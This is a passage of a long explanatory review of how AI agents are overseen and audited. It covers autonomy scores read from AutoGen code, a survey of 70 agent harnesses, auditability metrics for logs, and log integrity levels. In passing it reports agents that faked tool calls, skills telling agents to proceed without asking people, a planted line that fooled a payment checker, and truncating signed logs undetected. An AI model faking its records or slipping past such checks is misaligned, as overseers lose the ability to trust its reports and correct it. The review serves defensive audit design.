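Filtering everything before it reaches the log would protect clients but reduce observability. If Luna wrongly denies a deduction because it misread a client's income, an investigator needs to know the income. An operator also cannot go without logs where a law requires them. One compromise is to replace each sensitive item with a consistent placeholder in the main log and keep the originals in a separate encrypted store. Few people can open this store, and it deletes its contents after a set period.

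A combined scenario would show the conflict between protecting private data and keeping enough records to reconstruct answers. The team could put 1,000 fake tax file numbers into test queries, then search the logs, the memory and both databases for them. The response measure might allow no more than five outside the encrypted store, while requiring an investigator to reconstruct 19 of 20 sampled answers. Because the team would know how many numbers it had planted, it could also calculate the share that leaked.

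### Targets without results

The figures in the table, including "95% accuracy", are all targets the team set. Lu and colleagues assessed the revised design through discussion and analysis, and they report no measurements showing that Luna met any of the seven.

The related paper on the tax assistant goes further, though it also reports no scores. The team used DeepEval, an open-source testing framework in which a language model grades the answers. Tax professionals and representatives of the tax office helped the team build test cases covering ordinary questions, complicated deductions and cross-border cases. The tests revealed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, which the team addressed by changing the workflow. All of this took place before deployment, partly in simulated environments.

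Guardrail 4 of the standard the evaluators chose calls for measurable acceptance criteria, a written justification for each threshold, and a test report with detailed results for every case. Luna's targets could serve as the criteria. Empathetic AI may have the justifications and test report in its files, but Lu and colleagues don't explain why the target is 95% for accuracy and 99% for privacy.

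The team would also need several hundred test questions to distinguish a system that meets the target from one that falls a few points short. If Luna answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Independence is another problem. Two of the paper's nine authors work for Empathetic AI, and the others invented the method being tested. Empathetic AI advertises in its own profile that it is "Backed by CSIRO's Data61 for AI agents evaluation", so a favourable review has some commercial value. The paper discloses these affiliations, and insiders can explain a design better than anyone else, but neither group had much reason to look for cases where the method failed.

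Lu and colleagues name software architects, developers and product managers as the stakeholders. They mention no accountants or taxpayers, although ATAM normally brings in users. An accountant might have asked who would be liable for a wrong answer. eCommerceNews Australia's *Empathetic AI unveils Empathetic AI Labs, a finance-grade AI agents suite* (2026) notes that tax professionals remain responsible for the quality of their advice and filings. That article covers a new version of Luna that has source citations and guardrails, and gives no performance figures either.

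Even so, the review exposed missing components. Luna could not learn from feedback or quickly reuse earlier answers, it had no observability, and its privacy filter covered only one of the places where personal data can appear. The team changed the design only after someone had written a scenario about each of these gaps. An experienced engineer might have noticed the lack of logging without a formal method, and nobody ran a conventional ATAM review of Luna for comparison, so the case can't show how much the new method added. It also doesn't report how many hours the review took, which another team would want to know before trying the method.

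### One check at the end or several along the way

The Luna team replaced a single filter on the user's prompt with guardrails across all components. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, both from the software company Red Hat, ran an experiment to try to answer the general design question of whether to concentrate checks in one place or spread them out. They published it as *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on AI Research (ICAIR).

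They built a system of three agents to answer questions. One classified the question, one retrieved information and drafted an answer, and one summarised it. They then ran the system with three kinds of governance, by which they mean the rules and checks on the agents:

- **Centralised:** one check on the final answer.
- **Distributed:** each agent checks its own output and can try again if the output fails.
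- **Hybrid:** the system adds checks when its confidence in the retrieved information is low.

Each version answered the same 50 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1 using DeepEval, with custom definitions of helpfulness and transparency. Transparency meant how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools.

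| Average over 50 questions | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Retrieval confidence | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.87 |

Distributed checking raised the transparency score by 0.18 but took more than four and a half times as long as centralised checking, because the agents ran more checks and retries. The small differences in helpfulness and task completion may be due to chance. With 50 questions, one answer scoring 0 instead of 1 lowers the average by 0.02, and Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee report no repeated runs or measure of spread.

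The transparency gain is large enough to take more seriously, but its cause is unclear. The distributed version had more checks and also put them in different places, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. A fairer test would give the centralised controller the same number of checks and retries. DeepEval also supplied both the checks inside the system and the final scores. Agents that retry until they pass its checks may therefore simply produce the kind of text it scores highly, and no one verified that the explanations were true.

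The results also contradict what Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee expected. Before the experiment, they rated transparency "High" for centralised and hybrid systems and "Medium to High" for distributed ones, reasoning that a central record is easier to trace, but the distributed system scored higher than the other two. They still recommend both hybrid and distributed systems where audit trails matter, although the hybrid scored no better than the centralised version. The predictions and the scores may rest on different ideas of transparency, because an agent can explain each step clearly in a system whose overall course is hard to reconstruct.

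The paper also concludes that where governance is placed affects safety, but none of its six measures tests this. The code is public, but the paper doesn't name the language model that ran the agents or the one that scored them. With these limits, it is useful as a pilot study, and its firmest result is that extra checks can be slow.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers better support for checking an agent's work before the end of a run. It traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between an error entering and becoming visible. In 85 of the runs, the error had spread from one part of the system to another, typically as a false belief that one agent passed to a second, which then acted on it. Checking only the final answer is too late to prevent actions taken along the way. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often earlier checks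 would have interrupted runs that were going well.

The delay is a practical concern for Luna because its efficiency target allows less than one second to answer a repeated question, and the new guardrails apply to every component involved in answering it. Simple filters that look for tax file numbers would probably be fast enough, but checks that call a language model, like those in the ICAIR experiment, probably would not. The Luna team would need to time the guardrails before promising both the guardrails and the one-second target.

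## Reading autonomy and oversight from source code

The review of Luna depended on documents and explanations from the people who built it. An outsider with the source code can check some of the same things without their help. In February 2025, Cihon and colleagues published a way to score an agent's autonomy without running it, by reading its orchestration code, the part of the harness that starts the agents, passes messages between them and controls when they stop. This costs less than a live test and is safer, because a live test of whether a refund agent asks before paying has to let it make payments.

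### Five attributes, three levels

The method divides autonomy into impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment in which it takes them. Oversight covers orchestration (how long the agents may continue by themselves), the human in the loop (when the harness pauses for a person's response) and observability. Each attribute gets a score of lower, middle or higher autonomy.

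Cihon and colleagues tied the scores to settings in AutoGen, an open-source Microsoft framework for building applications from several agents that message each other. Docker, in the second row, runs code in a container isolated from the rest of the computer.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution is off | Code execution is off, but the instructions tell the agent to execute functions | Nothing turns code execution off |
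| Environment | Docker, no browser | Docker, with a browser | No Docker |
| Orchestration | At most one automatic round or reply | More than one, up to a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` is `ALWAYS` | `TERMINATE`, or a mixture | `NEVER` |
| Observability | A display is configured | Caching, logging or tracing | No logging or similar |

To score the fourth row, a reviewer searches the code for `human_input_mode`, notes its value for each agent and looks up the score in the table. AG2, a fork of AutoGen, documents the three values. Under `NEVER`, the harness does not request human input. Under `TERMINATE`, the default, it requests input only when the conversation meets a stopping condition. Under `ALWAYS`, it requests input every time, but the person can skip the request and let the agent reply by itself. If an employee skips every request, the agent runs much as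 it would under `NEVER`, but the reviewer still gives the code the score for the closest oversight.

Suppose the shop had built its refund agent in AutoGen from three agents. A clerk reads claims and plans what to do, a payer calls the tools and runs short scripts to calculate partial refunds, and a supervisor relays messages to and from an employee.

| Attribute | What the reviewer finds | Score |
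|---|---|---|
| Actions | The payer can run code | Higher |
| Environment | The code runs in Docker, and a browser is available for checking parcel deliveries | Middle |
| Orchestration | The payer can send eight automatic replies in a row | Middle |
| Human in the loop | `ALWAYS` for the supervisor, `NEVER` for the clerk and payer | Middle |
| Observability | The harness keeps logs but has no display | Middle |

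Changing the supervisor's setting from `ALWAYS` to `NEVER` would raise the fourth score to "higher" and leave the other scores unchanged. The sample code in AG2's *Human in the Loop* also pairs a human's agent set to `ALWAYS` with an AI agent set to `NEVER`, so a developer who copies it will get a "middle" score even if they haven't thought about oversight.

### Ten AutoGen applications

Three researchers tried the method on ten applications. Five were the most-starred projects that depended on AutoGen, and the researchers chose the other five as significant in their own right. One of these was AutoGen Studio, a tool for assembling teams of agents with little programming. The researchers scored each application independently and then reached a consensus.

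| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Applications on which all three raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.47 |

Most of the applications could do a lot with little supervision, but all kept some kind of record. Ten hand-picked projects can't represent agents in general, and their developers had an obvious reason to choose a framework built for taking actions.

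The scale measures autonomy, so a "lower" observability score means that people can see more of what the agent does, and a "higher" score means that there is no logging (Appendix A.2). The table gives five systems a lower score for observability, although Cihon and colleagues write that no system received lower scores on actions or observability. They suggest that open-source developers' interest in transparency explains the result, which makes sense only if they meant that no application had *poor* observability. The table is therefore right, apart from one entry. All three raters gave Dream Team, a software development application, a middle score for observability, but the table lists it as lower. This may be a slip or a later decision that the paper does not explain.

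The confusion would be easy to repeat. A buyer who sees "observability: lower" on a summary sheet will probably take it as bad news.

### How far the raters agreed

Two people who score by tossing coins will agree half the time, so the plain share of matching scores makes raters look better than they are. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

*P* is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score. *Pₑ* is the share that would match if raters drew scores at random from the overall mix of scores. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance alone gives about 0. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

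The overall kappa, pooled across all five attributes, was 0.64. Part of that value comes from the raters noticing that most applications can act freely and all of them keep records. The five separate values average only 0.54.

The raters agreed on actions exactly as often as on orchestration, although the kappa of 0.30 for actions looks like the method's worst failure. For both attributes, they were unanimous on seven applications and split two to one on three, so 80% of pairs matched. The kappas differ because of *Pₑ*, the agreement expected by chance. For actions, 25 of the 30 individual scores were "higher", so *Pₑ* was 71%, which left little room for agreement above chance. The orchestration scores varied more, so *Pₑ* was only 40% and the same 80% agreement gave a kappa of 0.67.

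The pilot can't show whether people can judge actions reliably, because the applications hardly differed. Kappa also depends heavily on one score. One rater scored a research agent called Sibyl System lower for actions than the other two did. If that score had matched theirs, kappa would have risen from 0.30 to 0.42.

The raters had more real difficulty with observability, where they were unanimous on only half the applications. But in all five disagreements, the ratings were just one level apart. Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements the same, however far apart the ratings are. Cihon and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha in a form that accounts for the order of the levels, and it was 0.77 for observability.

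The same rater disagreed with the other two in 12 of the 16 splits across all attributes, and those two matched on 46 of 50 scores. Perhaps they interpreted the rules the same way and the third rater did not. If so, clearer rules could resolve much of the disagreement, and there is some evidence that they help. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, classified instructions that loosen or tighten human oversight of agents. After they rewrote their codebook to settle the cases that had caused trouble, their two coders, one of them a language model, agreed more.

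### What the code shows and what it leaves out

Reviewers can use code to check a vendor's description and to see how defaults influence developers. Cihon and colleagues found that developers readily used AutoGen's ready-made arrangements for human oversight, which suggests that one careful choice by a framework's makers could improve many applications. Composio, a platform for connecting agents to tools, was an exception because it consistently overrode the default and ran code outside Docker.

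Custom tools are harder to assess. The score for actions depends mostly on whether the agent can run code. A refund agent with code execution switched off would get a lower score, or a middle one if its instructions told it to execute functions. But if its developer has written a function that pays refunds, the agent can still empty the shop's account. Docker wouldn't prevent this, because a container limits what the agent can do to the computer and has no effect on a valid payment request that reaches the bank. Cihon and colleagues say their raters had difficulty for similar reasons, because developers add their own tools or a second framework, and calls to outside systems can widen an environment that looks closed. A reviewer has to read each function to find out what it can change.

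Sub-agents also make a system hard to score. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG (an application for answering questions from data), one agent consults a person, but the agents that do the work do not. Appendix A.2 puts a mixture of settings at the middle level, but the consensus was "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG. The person may be a fallback in one and the main source of input in the other, but the rules don't distinguish between these roles, and no single score describes either arrangement well.

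The refund agent has the same weakness. Its supervisor asks the employee for input, but the payer sends the money, and the payer's setting is `NEVER`. The reviewer needs to trace every path from the clerk to the payment function and check whether each one goes through the supervisor. If the clerk can message the payer directly, the employee may be approving summaries of refunds that have already gone out.

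The raters struggled to separate logs that might help a developer from logs that make a user aware of what the agent is doing. The appendix gives a display a better score than a log to try to make this distinction, but code that writes to a display doesn't show who, if anyone, is looking at it. The shop could show every refund live and in detail on a screen that no one sees.

The value of an approval depends on what the person is approving. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on the kinds of action involved. Frequent requests can be worse than well-chosen ones. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists approval fatigue and overtrust among the factors that weaken human checks on coding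 agents, and recommends quick review for routine updates and closer scrutiny for changes to areas such as authentication. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents with adjustable autonomy, drew on a survey of 21 experienced developers, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. `ALWAYS` gets the best score on the scale but may not provide the best oversight, which matters when a law requires effective oversight.

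One remedy is to record the timing of each approval and the type of action it covers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 papers and other documents about agents, counted a general statement about a human in the loop as only "partial" evidence unless both were clear. A code reviewer could adopt the same rule, giving partial credit for "asks a human" and full credit for "asks before any call to the refund tool."

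Newer frameworks make this easier to read. Microsoft's *Tool approval* documentation describes how a developer can mark each function as always requiring human approval. In the refund agent's code, a reviewer could see that cash refunds need approval and store credit does not. But the agent only pauses and returns a request, and the program that called it must get the answer from a person. A careless developer could write that program to approve every request. The agent's own code would still look correct, so the review has to include the calling program.

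Some controls are not in the code. Sanko and Tian examined 1.53 million "skills", packages of written instructions that agents load when a task calls for them. Some skills contain instructions to proceed without asking or to use an option that suppresses prompts. Security scanners look mainly for attacks and often miss these instructions. The shop could therefore add a skill with an instruction not to ask the employee about small claims. Every score in the table would stay the same, although a payment block in the harness would still work.

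Users can also choose settings. Platforms such as AutoGen Studio and Composio let people build applications with different degrees of autonomy, so a score for the platform's code is weak evidence about any particular agent built on it.

Finally, the flags go out of date. Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* warns of breaking changes and new programming interfaces, so a search for the old settings in newer code could find nothing. Under the scoring rules, an empty result often means higher autonomy, so a reviewer who searched for the wrong names could easily record an agent as dangerously autonomous when it isn't. Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* announcement describes a rebuilt AutoGen Studio in which users can watch agents' actions live and pause them, so the scores for that application are out of date. By February 2026, Microsoft (2026) was describing its Agent Framework as AutoGen's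 successor. AutoGen now gets only fixes and security patches, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, and AG2's *Release history* shows that AG2 has also put its version of the original code into maintenance mode.

The five attributes can still apply when the settings change, but someone has to write and test new flags for each framework. Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend the method to every open-source AutoGen application with AI-assisted grading. Today's coding models could probably read that much code cheaply, but they would need better rules than the pilot had. Otherwise, they would quickly apply one rater's interpretation of the rules to every application.

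### Seventy agent projects

Wei's later study, *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), covered far more projects and addressed broader questions. It compared 70 publicly available agent systems, including OpenHands, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. Wei finalized the list on 23 March 2026. Source code was available for 67 of the systems. For the other three, Wei used public technical material and, for Anthropic's Claude Code, a leaked copy of the source.

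The researchers investigated each project one module at a time under a fixed protocol, then regrouped the notes to compare projects. AI agents found files and gathered possible evidence, which human researchers checked before deciding on a classification. The final classification covers five dimensions: sub-agents, context management, tools, safety mechanisms and orchestration. For large projects, the protocol allowed the researchers to read a sample of the source code if they recorded what they had covered.

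Source code sometimes showed that a project's own description was inaccurate. Several systems appeared to let agents start further agents to great depth, but their code set explicit limits. Of the 70 projects, 49 supported sub-agents, so the difficulty of working out which agent answers to a person is not unique to AutoGen.

Under safety mechanisms, Wei looked at approval, isolation and audit. Approval had three options (none, confirmation by a person, or a policy that sets when approval is necessary), but Wei gives no figures for them. Isolation and audit had four options each.

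| Isolation | Share | Audit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic logging | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records of actions, actors and times | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox, with fine-grained limits | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

The audit column is more worrying. Three-quarters of the projects had either no trail of security events or only plain logs, and just 5% had records designed to reveal later changes. The shop requires a log that the agent can't alter, which would rule out nearly all of these projects unless the shop added one itself. This is consistent with the good observability scores in the AutoGen pilot, because a live display helps someone monitor an agent but may not leave a record for later investigation.

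Wei also reports that more capable projects do not always have mature safety controls. Some could take powerful actions with only modest oversight, while others with narrower abilities had invested in safety early. This finding is a useful warning to buyers who take a long feature list as a sign of careful engineering. A few counterexamples are enough to support this limited claim, but Wei gives no table comparing capability with governance, and the study can't show how strongly the two are related.

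Wei found that some controls tend to occur together. Wei reports that every project with container isolation also had a policy engine (a component that applies rules about what the agent may do), compared with 23% of the other projects. However, some of the statistics published with this finding cannot be right. Wei gives a "support" of 0.89, defined as the share of all projects that have both features. Only 31% of projects have container isolation, so the support can't exceed 0.31. Counting every form of isolation would raise that limit only to 0.83. The reported "lift", which compares how often two features occur together with how often they would by chance, is 3.4, but the other published figures imply about 2.1.

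Some of the percentages in the table also cannot be exact, because no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 45%, 35% or 5%. They are presumably approximations, and the 5% with tamper-evident records must be three or four projects.

These errors matter more because the study has a single named author, Wei, who has not published the project reports or coded data. Readers could repeat the work using the list of projects and the summary of the coding categories, but they cannot look up why a given project was coded "no audit".

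The main check on the coding was a second look at 15 projects, which produced 94% agreement before discussion. Wei reports no kappa, and the AutoGen pilot showed that the same raw agreement can go with a respectable kappa or a poor one. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 94% means a kappa of 0.88, but if most projects share the same codes and chance would produce 90%, it means 0.40. It is also unclear whether the second look was independent. Sanko and Tian refused to count agreement as a test of reliability where their human coder had reviewed labels proposed by a language model, because seeing a proposal can sway the reviewer. Wei's 94% has the same problem if the reviewers could see the first set of codes.

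Using AI agents to search the code seems sensible, since 70 projects would be a lot for one person to read unaided. But findings that a feature is present are safer than findings that it is absent. A human can check a reported sandbox by opening the file, but has no file to check when an agent overlooks an audit module. Reading only samples of large projects adds to the risk of missing code. Some projects labeled "no audit" could therefore contain audit code that nobody found.

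The projects aren't entirely independent either. Wei reports that 16 of them are variants of OpenClaw or related to it, so a design choice that several of these inherited would count several times.

For these reasons, the 40% with no audit is best treated as a rough upper estimate for this group of projects. The finding that tamper-evident records are rare is more reliable. Even if the search had missed as many as it found, only about one project in ten would have them.

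## Measuring whether an agent can be audited

A log that nobody can alter may still omit a fact an auditor needs, such as who approved a payment. In *Auditable Agents* (first released in April 2026), Nian and colleagues try to define what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a verdict.

They treat accountability as the goal and auditability as the system property that makes it possible. Auditability depends on having enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing means reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. If the refund shop hires an auditor but keeps no log, she will probably be unable to reach a verdict, because the system isn't auditable. A shop with excellent records has an auditable system even if nobody examines them.

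Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is convincing for disputes about what an agent did. But auditability doesn't guarantee the fuller accountability that Xia and colleagues describe, which includes a remedy for the person harmed. For example, an auditor could prove that the agent wrongly refused a customer's $340 claim, but the customer might still not be paid.

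### The five parts of a verdict

On their account, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so auditability has five dimensions. The last column lists example failures from the refund agent.

| Part | Content | Dimension | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | The action under audit | Action recoverability | The log shows a refund but not the amount |
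| *c* | The context of the action | Lifecycle coverage | The log omits an earlier refusal by an employee |
| *ν* | Whether the action complied with a stated policy | Policy checkability | The log has no field for approvals |
| *r* | The component, or chain of components and people, responsible | Responsibility attribution | The log identifies the agent that paid but not the agent that told it to |
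| *σ* | The protection of the record against changes | Evidence integrity | A developer can edit the log |

The dimensions can fail separately, but they also depend on one another. Without evidence integrity, an auditor can't rely on any of the other four, and she can't check a policy about actions or phases that the log leaves out.

Nian and colleagues consider some candidates for a sixth dimension. They place timeliness under policy checkability and most of interpretability under action recoverability, and they treat privacy as a limit on how a team may collect and keep evidence. They admit that they have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough, and the derivation depends on what the verdict has to state. If the verdict also had to state whether the policy was fair, for example, the auditor would need evidence that none of the five dimensions covers.

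### Scoring one run

Nian and colleagues define ten metrics, two for each dimension. An invented run of the refund agent shows how they work. A customer asks for a $340 refund for a broken coffee machine, an employee refuses, and the agent gives the customer store credit instead.

| Step | Action | Phase | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Research | Everything needed |
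| 2 | Read the refund policy | Research | Everything needed |
| 3 | Look up earlier claims | Research | Everything needed |
| 4 | Ask an employee to approve a $340 refund | Approval | Nothing |
| 5 | Receive the refusal | Approval | Nothing |
| 6 | Ask the courier for a delivery photo | Retry | Tool and time only |
| 7 | Look up the rules on store credit | Retry | Tool and time only |
| 8 | Issue $340 in store credit | Payment | Everything needed |
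| 9 | Email the customer | Closing | Everything needed |
| 10 | Close the claim | Closing | Everything needed |

"Everything needed" here means four fields: tool, input, result and time. An auditor tries to use the log to check the shop's four policies.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| An employee approves any refund or credit above $200 before it goes out | Undecidable |
| The agent reads the refund policy before it pays | Complied |
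| Requests to the courier contain no card numbers | Undecidable |
| Every email about a claim links to the appeal form | Violated |

The scores follow from these two tables and a few more assumptions, which come after the results.

| Metric | Formula | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate (ACR) | Relevant actions in the log ÷ all relevant actions | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |
| Record fidelity (RF) | Average share of the needed fields that the log keeps, over the logged actions | (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.875 |
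| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Phases the auditor can identify ÷ all phases | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the phases she can't identify | 2 + 2 = 4 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Policies the log can settle ÷ all policies | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| Audit detection latency (ADL) | Time when the log first reveals a violation − time of the violation | 15:00 − 14:05 = 55 minutes |
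| Attribution completeness (AC) | Actions with a complete chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant actions | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |
| Attribution chain depth (ACD) | Links recovered ÷ all relevant actions | (5 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 2.1 |
| Integrity strength (IS) | A level from 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Verification cost (VC) | Time needed to verify the whole record | Nothing to verify |

For LPC, the auditor can see steps 6 and 7 but can't tell that they were a retry after a refusal, so she misses two phases. For ADL, the agent sent the faulty email at 14:05, and the harness saved its log at 15:00. For AC and ACD, each full chain has three links: the tool, the agent and the customer whose claim started the run. The log keeps all three links for five actions but omits the customer for three others. Developers can edit the database that holds the log, so the log's integrity level is 0.

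The metrics come in pairs because one number can hide a serious gap. A log could have an entry for every action, and so an ACR of 1, but omit nearly everything an auditor would need to reconstruct those actions. An LPC of 0.9 might mean that one step is missing or that a thousand are.

Some of the scores are easy to misread. SPDR counts the violated email policy as a success because the log is enough to determine whether the policy was violated. By convention, a team that writes no policies gets a perfect SPDR of 1. ADL stops counting once the violation could be found from the log, even if nobody looks. At the weekday shop, ADL could have been a few seconds even though a fraud report waited all weekend.

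A perfect AC would also leave out some of the people who matter most, because the chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to whoever started it. For the ten fraudulent refunds of $190, it would lead to the fraudster but not to the people who chose the agent's settings.

Measurement is also difficult in practice because an ordinary log doesn't show which actions are missing. The shop can tell that its log contains eight of ten actions only because it knows about all ten. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for LPC, which does not by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that the harness may need to mark the start and end of each phase. For most of the other scores, the shop would do best to stage test runs and observe them independently, or to compare the log with outside records such as the bank's.

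### How one missing field defeats an audit

The auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent followed the approval policy. She can see that $340 in store credit went out and when, but not whether an employee approved it, an employee refused and the agent issued it another way, or the agent never asked. More entries of the same kind would not help her find out.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *L* be the audit record and *π* a structural policy, meaning a rule that a program can check. Checking the policy gives one of three results, "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which means undecidable. If *π* needs a field *f*, and nothing recorded about any of the relevant steps includes *f*, then:

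*π*(*L*) = ⊥

To decide whether the agent followed the policy, the auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere in the record of the relevant steps. If one field, such as approval, is missing from that record, she can't decide, no matter how many entries the log has.

By the paper's own account, this result is not deep and follows almost directly from the definitions. It is still useful to an architect, because the fields must be chosen before the first run and can't be added to old entries later. It also gives an auditor a good reason to report undecidable policies separately. The shop is known to have complied with only one of its four policies, but it could report 75% compliance if it counted every policy without a proven violation as a success.

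Recording the field doesn't settle every case. An entry marked "approved" is little use if the auditor can't tell which payment it refers to, so the approval needs to identify the amount and the recipient. The field also isn't needed when the amount alone shows that the policy required no approval, as with a credit for $190, although the policy would still be undecidable under a strict reading of the definition. A sensible checker would require the approval field only when the amount exceeds $200.

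### Do existing logs record approvals?

In November 2026, two Google researchers reported that existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) took this finding from a study published a month earlier, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). The original finding is narrower than the summary suggests, because the study examined recorded test runs from public safety benchmarks, not logs from agents at work in companies.

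Kekatos and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could check an agent's history against rules such as this one:

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

In words, whenever an action *a* is destructive, someone approved *a* earlier. They wrote five such rules, for deletions, payments and other risky actions, and used an existing program to check the recorded histories against them. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from one benchmark, 6 of 483 from another and 2 of 571 from a third.

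Because the runs contained no approvals, the rules flagged every risky type of action. On one model's runs from the first benchmark, they caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). A checker produces false alarms like these when it treats a missing approval as a refusal instead of returning "undecidable". The researchers classed a stricter rule, which ties each approval to a particular action, as impossible to evaluate because none of 1,545 runs contained an approval.

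The main cause was the design of the tests. In the first benchmark, a simulated user gives only one instruction, so the agent has no opportunity to ask for approval. Kekatos and colleagues therefore examined a fourth benchmark, whose agents must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before the change. But the permission was in the conversation, and none of the 26 tools was designed to record approvals. A checking program would have to interpret a customer's "yes, go ahead", which is harder than reading an approval field.

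They propose twelve fields for each log event, including the time, the actor, the recipient, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. The harness has all of these when it calls a tool, so recording them should take little extra work. For the refund agent, the approval number could link the employee's decision to one payment, so a $340 credit without a number would suggest that no employee had approved it.

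### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify the entries without relying on the original system |

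A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so changing the $340 credit to $34 would leave a mismatch in the next entry. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint. A digital signature prevents this unless that person also holds the signing key. If the shop keeps both the log and the key, an auditor still has to trust the shop not to alter the log.

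Even level 3 has a gap that the scale does not cover. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a log with both signatures and hashes. The log's checks caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A shop employee could therefore delete the last hour of entries from a bad evening, and the log would still pass every check. One solution is to send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party every few minutes.

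Integrity also protects only what the harness wrote, which may have been false from the start. The agents that faked tool calls during OpenAI's July incident could have done so in a signed log. Kekatos and colleagues found a related weakness in a rule that allowed payments only to recipients already in the account's history. Planting a single false line in text that the checker read made it accept 94% of the payments it had flagged. When they changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made, the acceptance rate fell to zero. The two versions performed identically on runs without an attack, so testing a log only on honest claims would not reveal the difference.

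If a log is signed weeks after its entries were written, an auditor can use the signature to check whether anyone has changed the entries since the signing, but not whether anyone changed them before it.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets all seven thresholds. ACR, RF, LPC, SPDR, AC and IS must each reach a minimum, and GB must not exceed a maximum. The other three metrics describe how much time and resources an audit would take and don't affect whether the run is auditable.

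Suppose the refund shop requires at least 0.9 for ACR, LPC and AC, 0.8 for RF, 1 for SPDR and level 2 for integrity, with a gap of no more than two steps. Its run meets only the RF threshold, so the run is not auditable. If the shop loosens the thresholds to match the run's scores, the same run with the same log becomes auditable. A vendor's claim that its agent is auditable is therefore of little use without the thresholds.

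The paper gives no threshold values. It says they depend on the risks, regulations and policies involved, and suggests setting them by asking experts, working from regulations or running benchmarks. It doesn't say who should decide. The company being audited has an interest in low thresholds, so the decision should belong mainly to whoever will rely on the verdict. For the refund agent, the shop's outside auditor could decide after hearing from the developers what each kind of record would cost and from complaint staff which disputes they can't resolve. In a regulated field, a regulator might set minimum values. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the scores.

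A percentage may also be the wrong kind of threshold. The log of the invented run is missing only two of ten actions, but those two show that an employee refused the payment. An ACR threshold of 0.8 would accept this log. It would be safer to require complete records for a short list of actions and policies, such as approvals and payments, and to apply percentages to the rest.

All seven thresholds reward more recording. An auditable system remains auditable if no score gets worse and the gap doesn't grow, so the definition never penalises a shop for keeping card numbers it doesn't need. Luna's review showed that complete logging can easily store data that a privacy filter missed, so a team that adopts these thresholds also needs a privacy scenario to limit what it keeps.

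### Evidence before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues group the tools that support an audit by when they are used. Before deployment, a team can detect gaps in the code and settings, but it can't know what the agent will do. During a run, software can enforce rules and create protected records only for actions that pass through it. Afterwards, an auditor can work out what happened from the surviving evidence, but can't recover data that nobody recorded. The paper offers one piece of evidence for each stage.

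#### Detection

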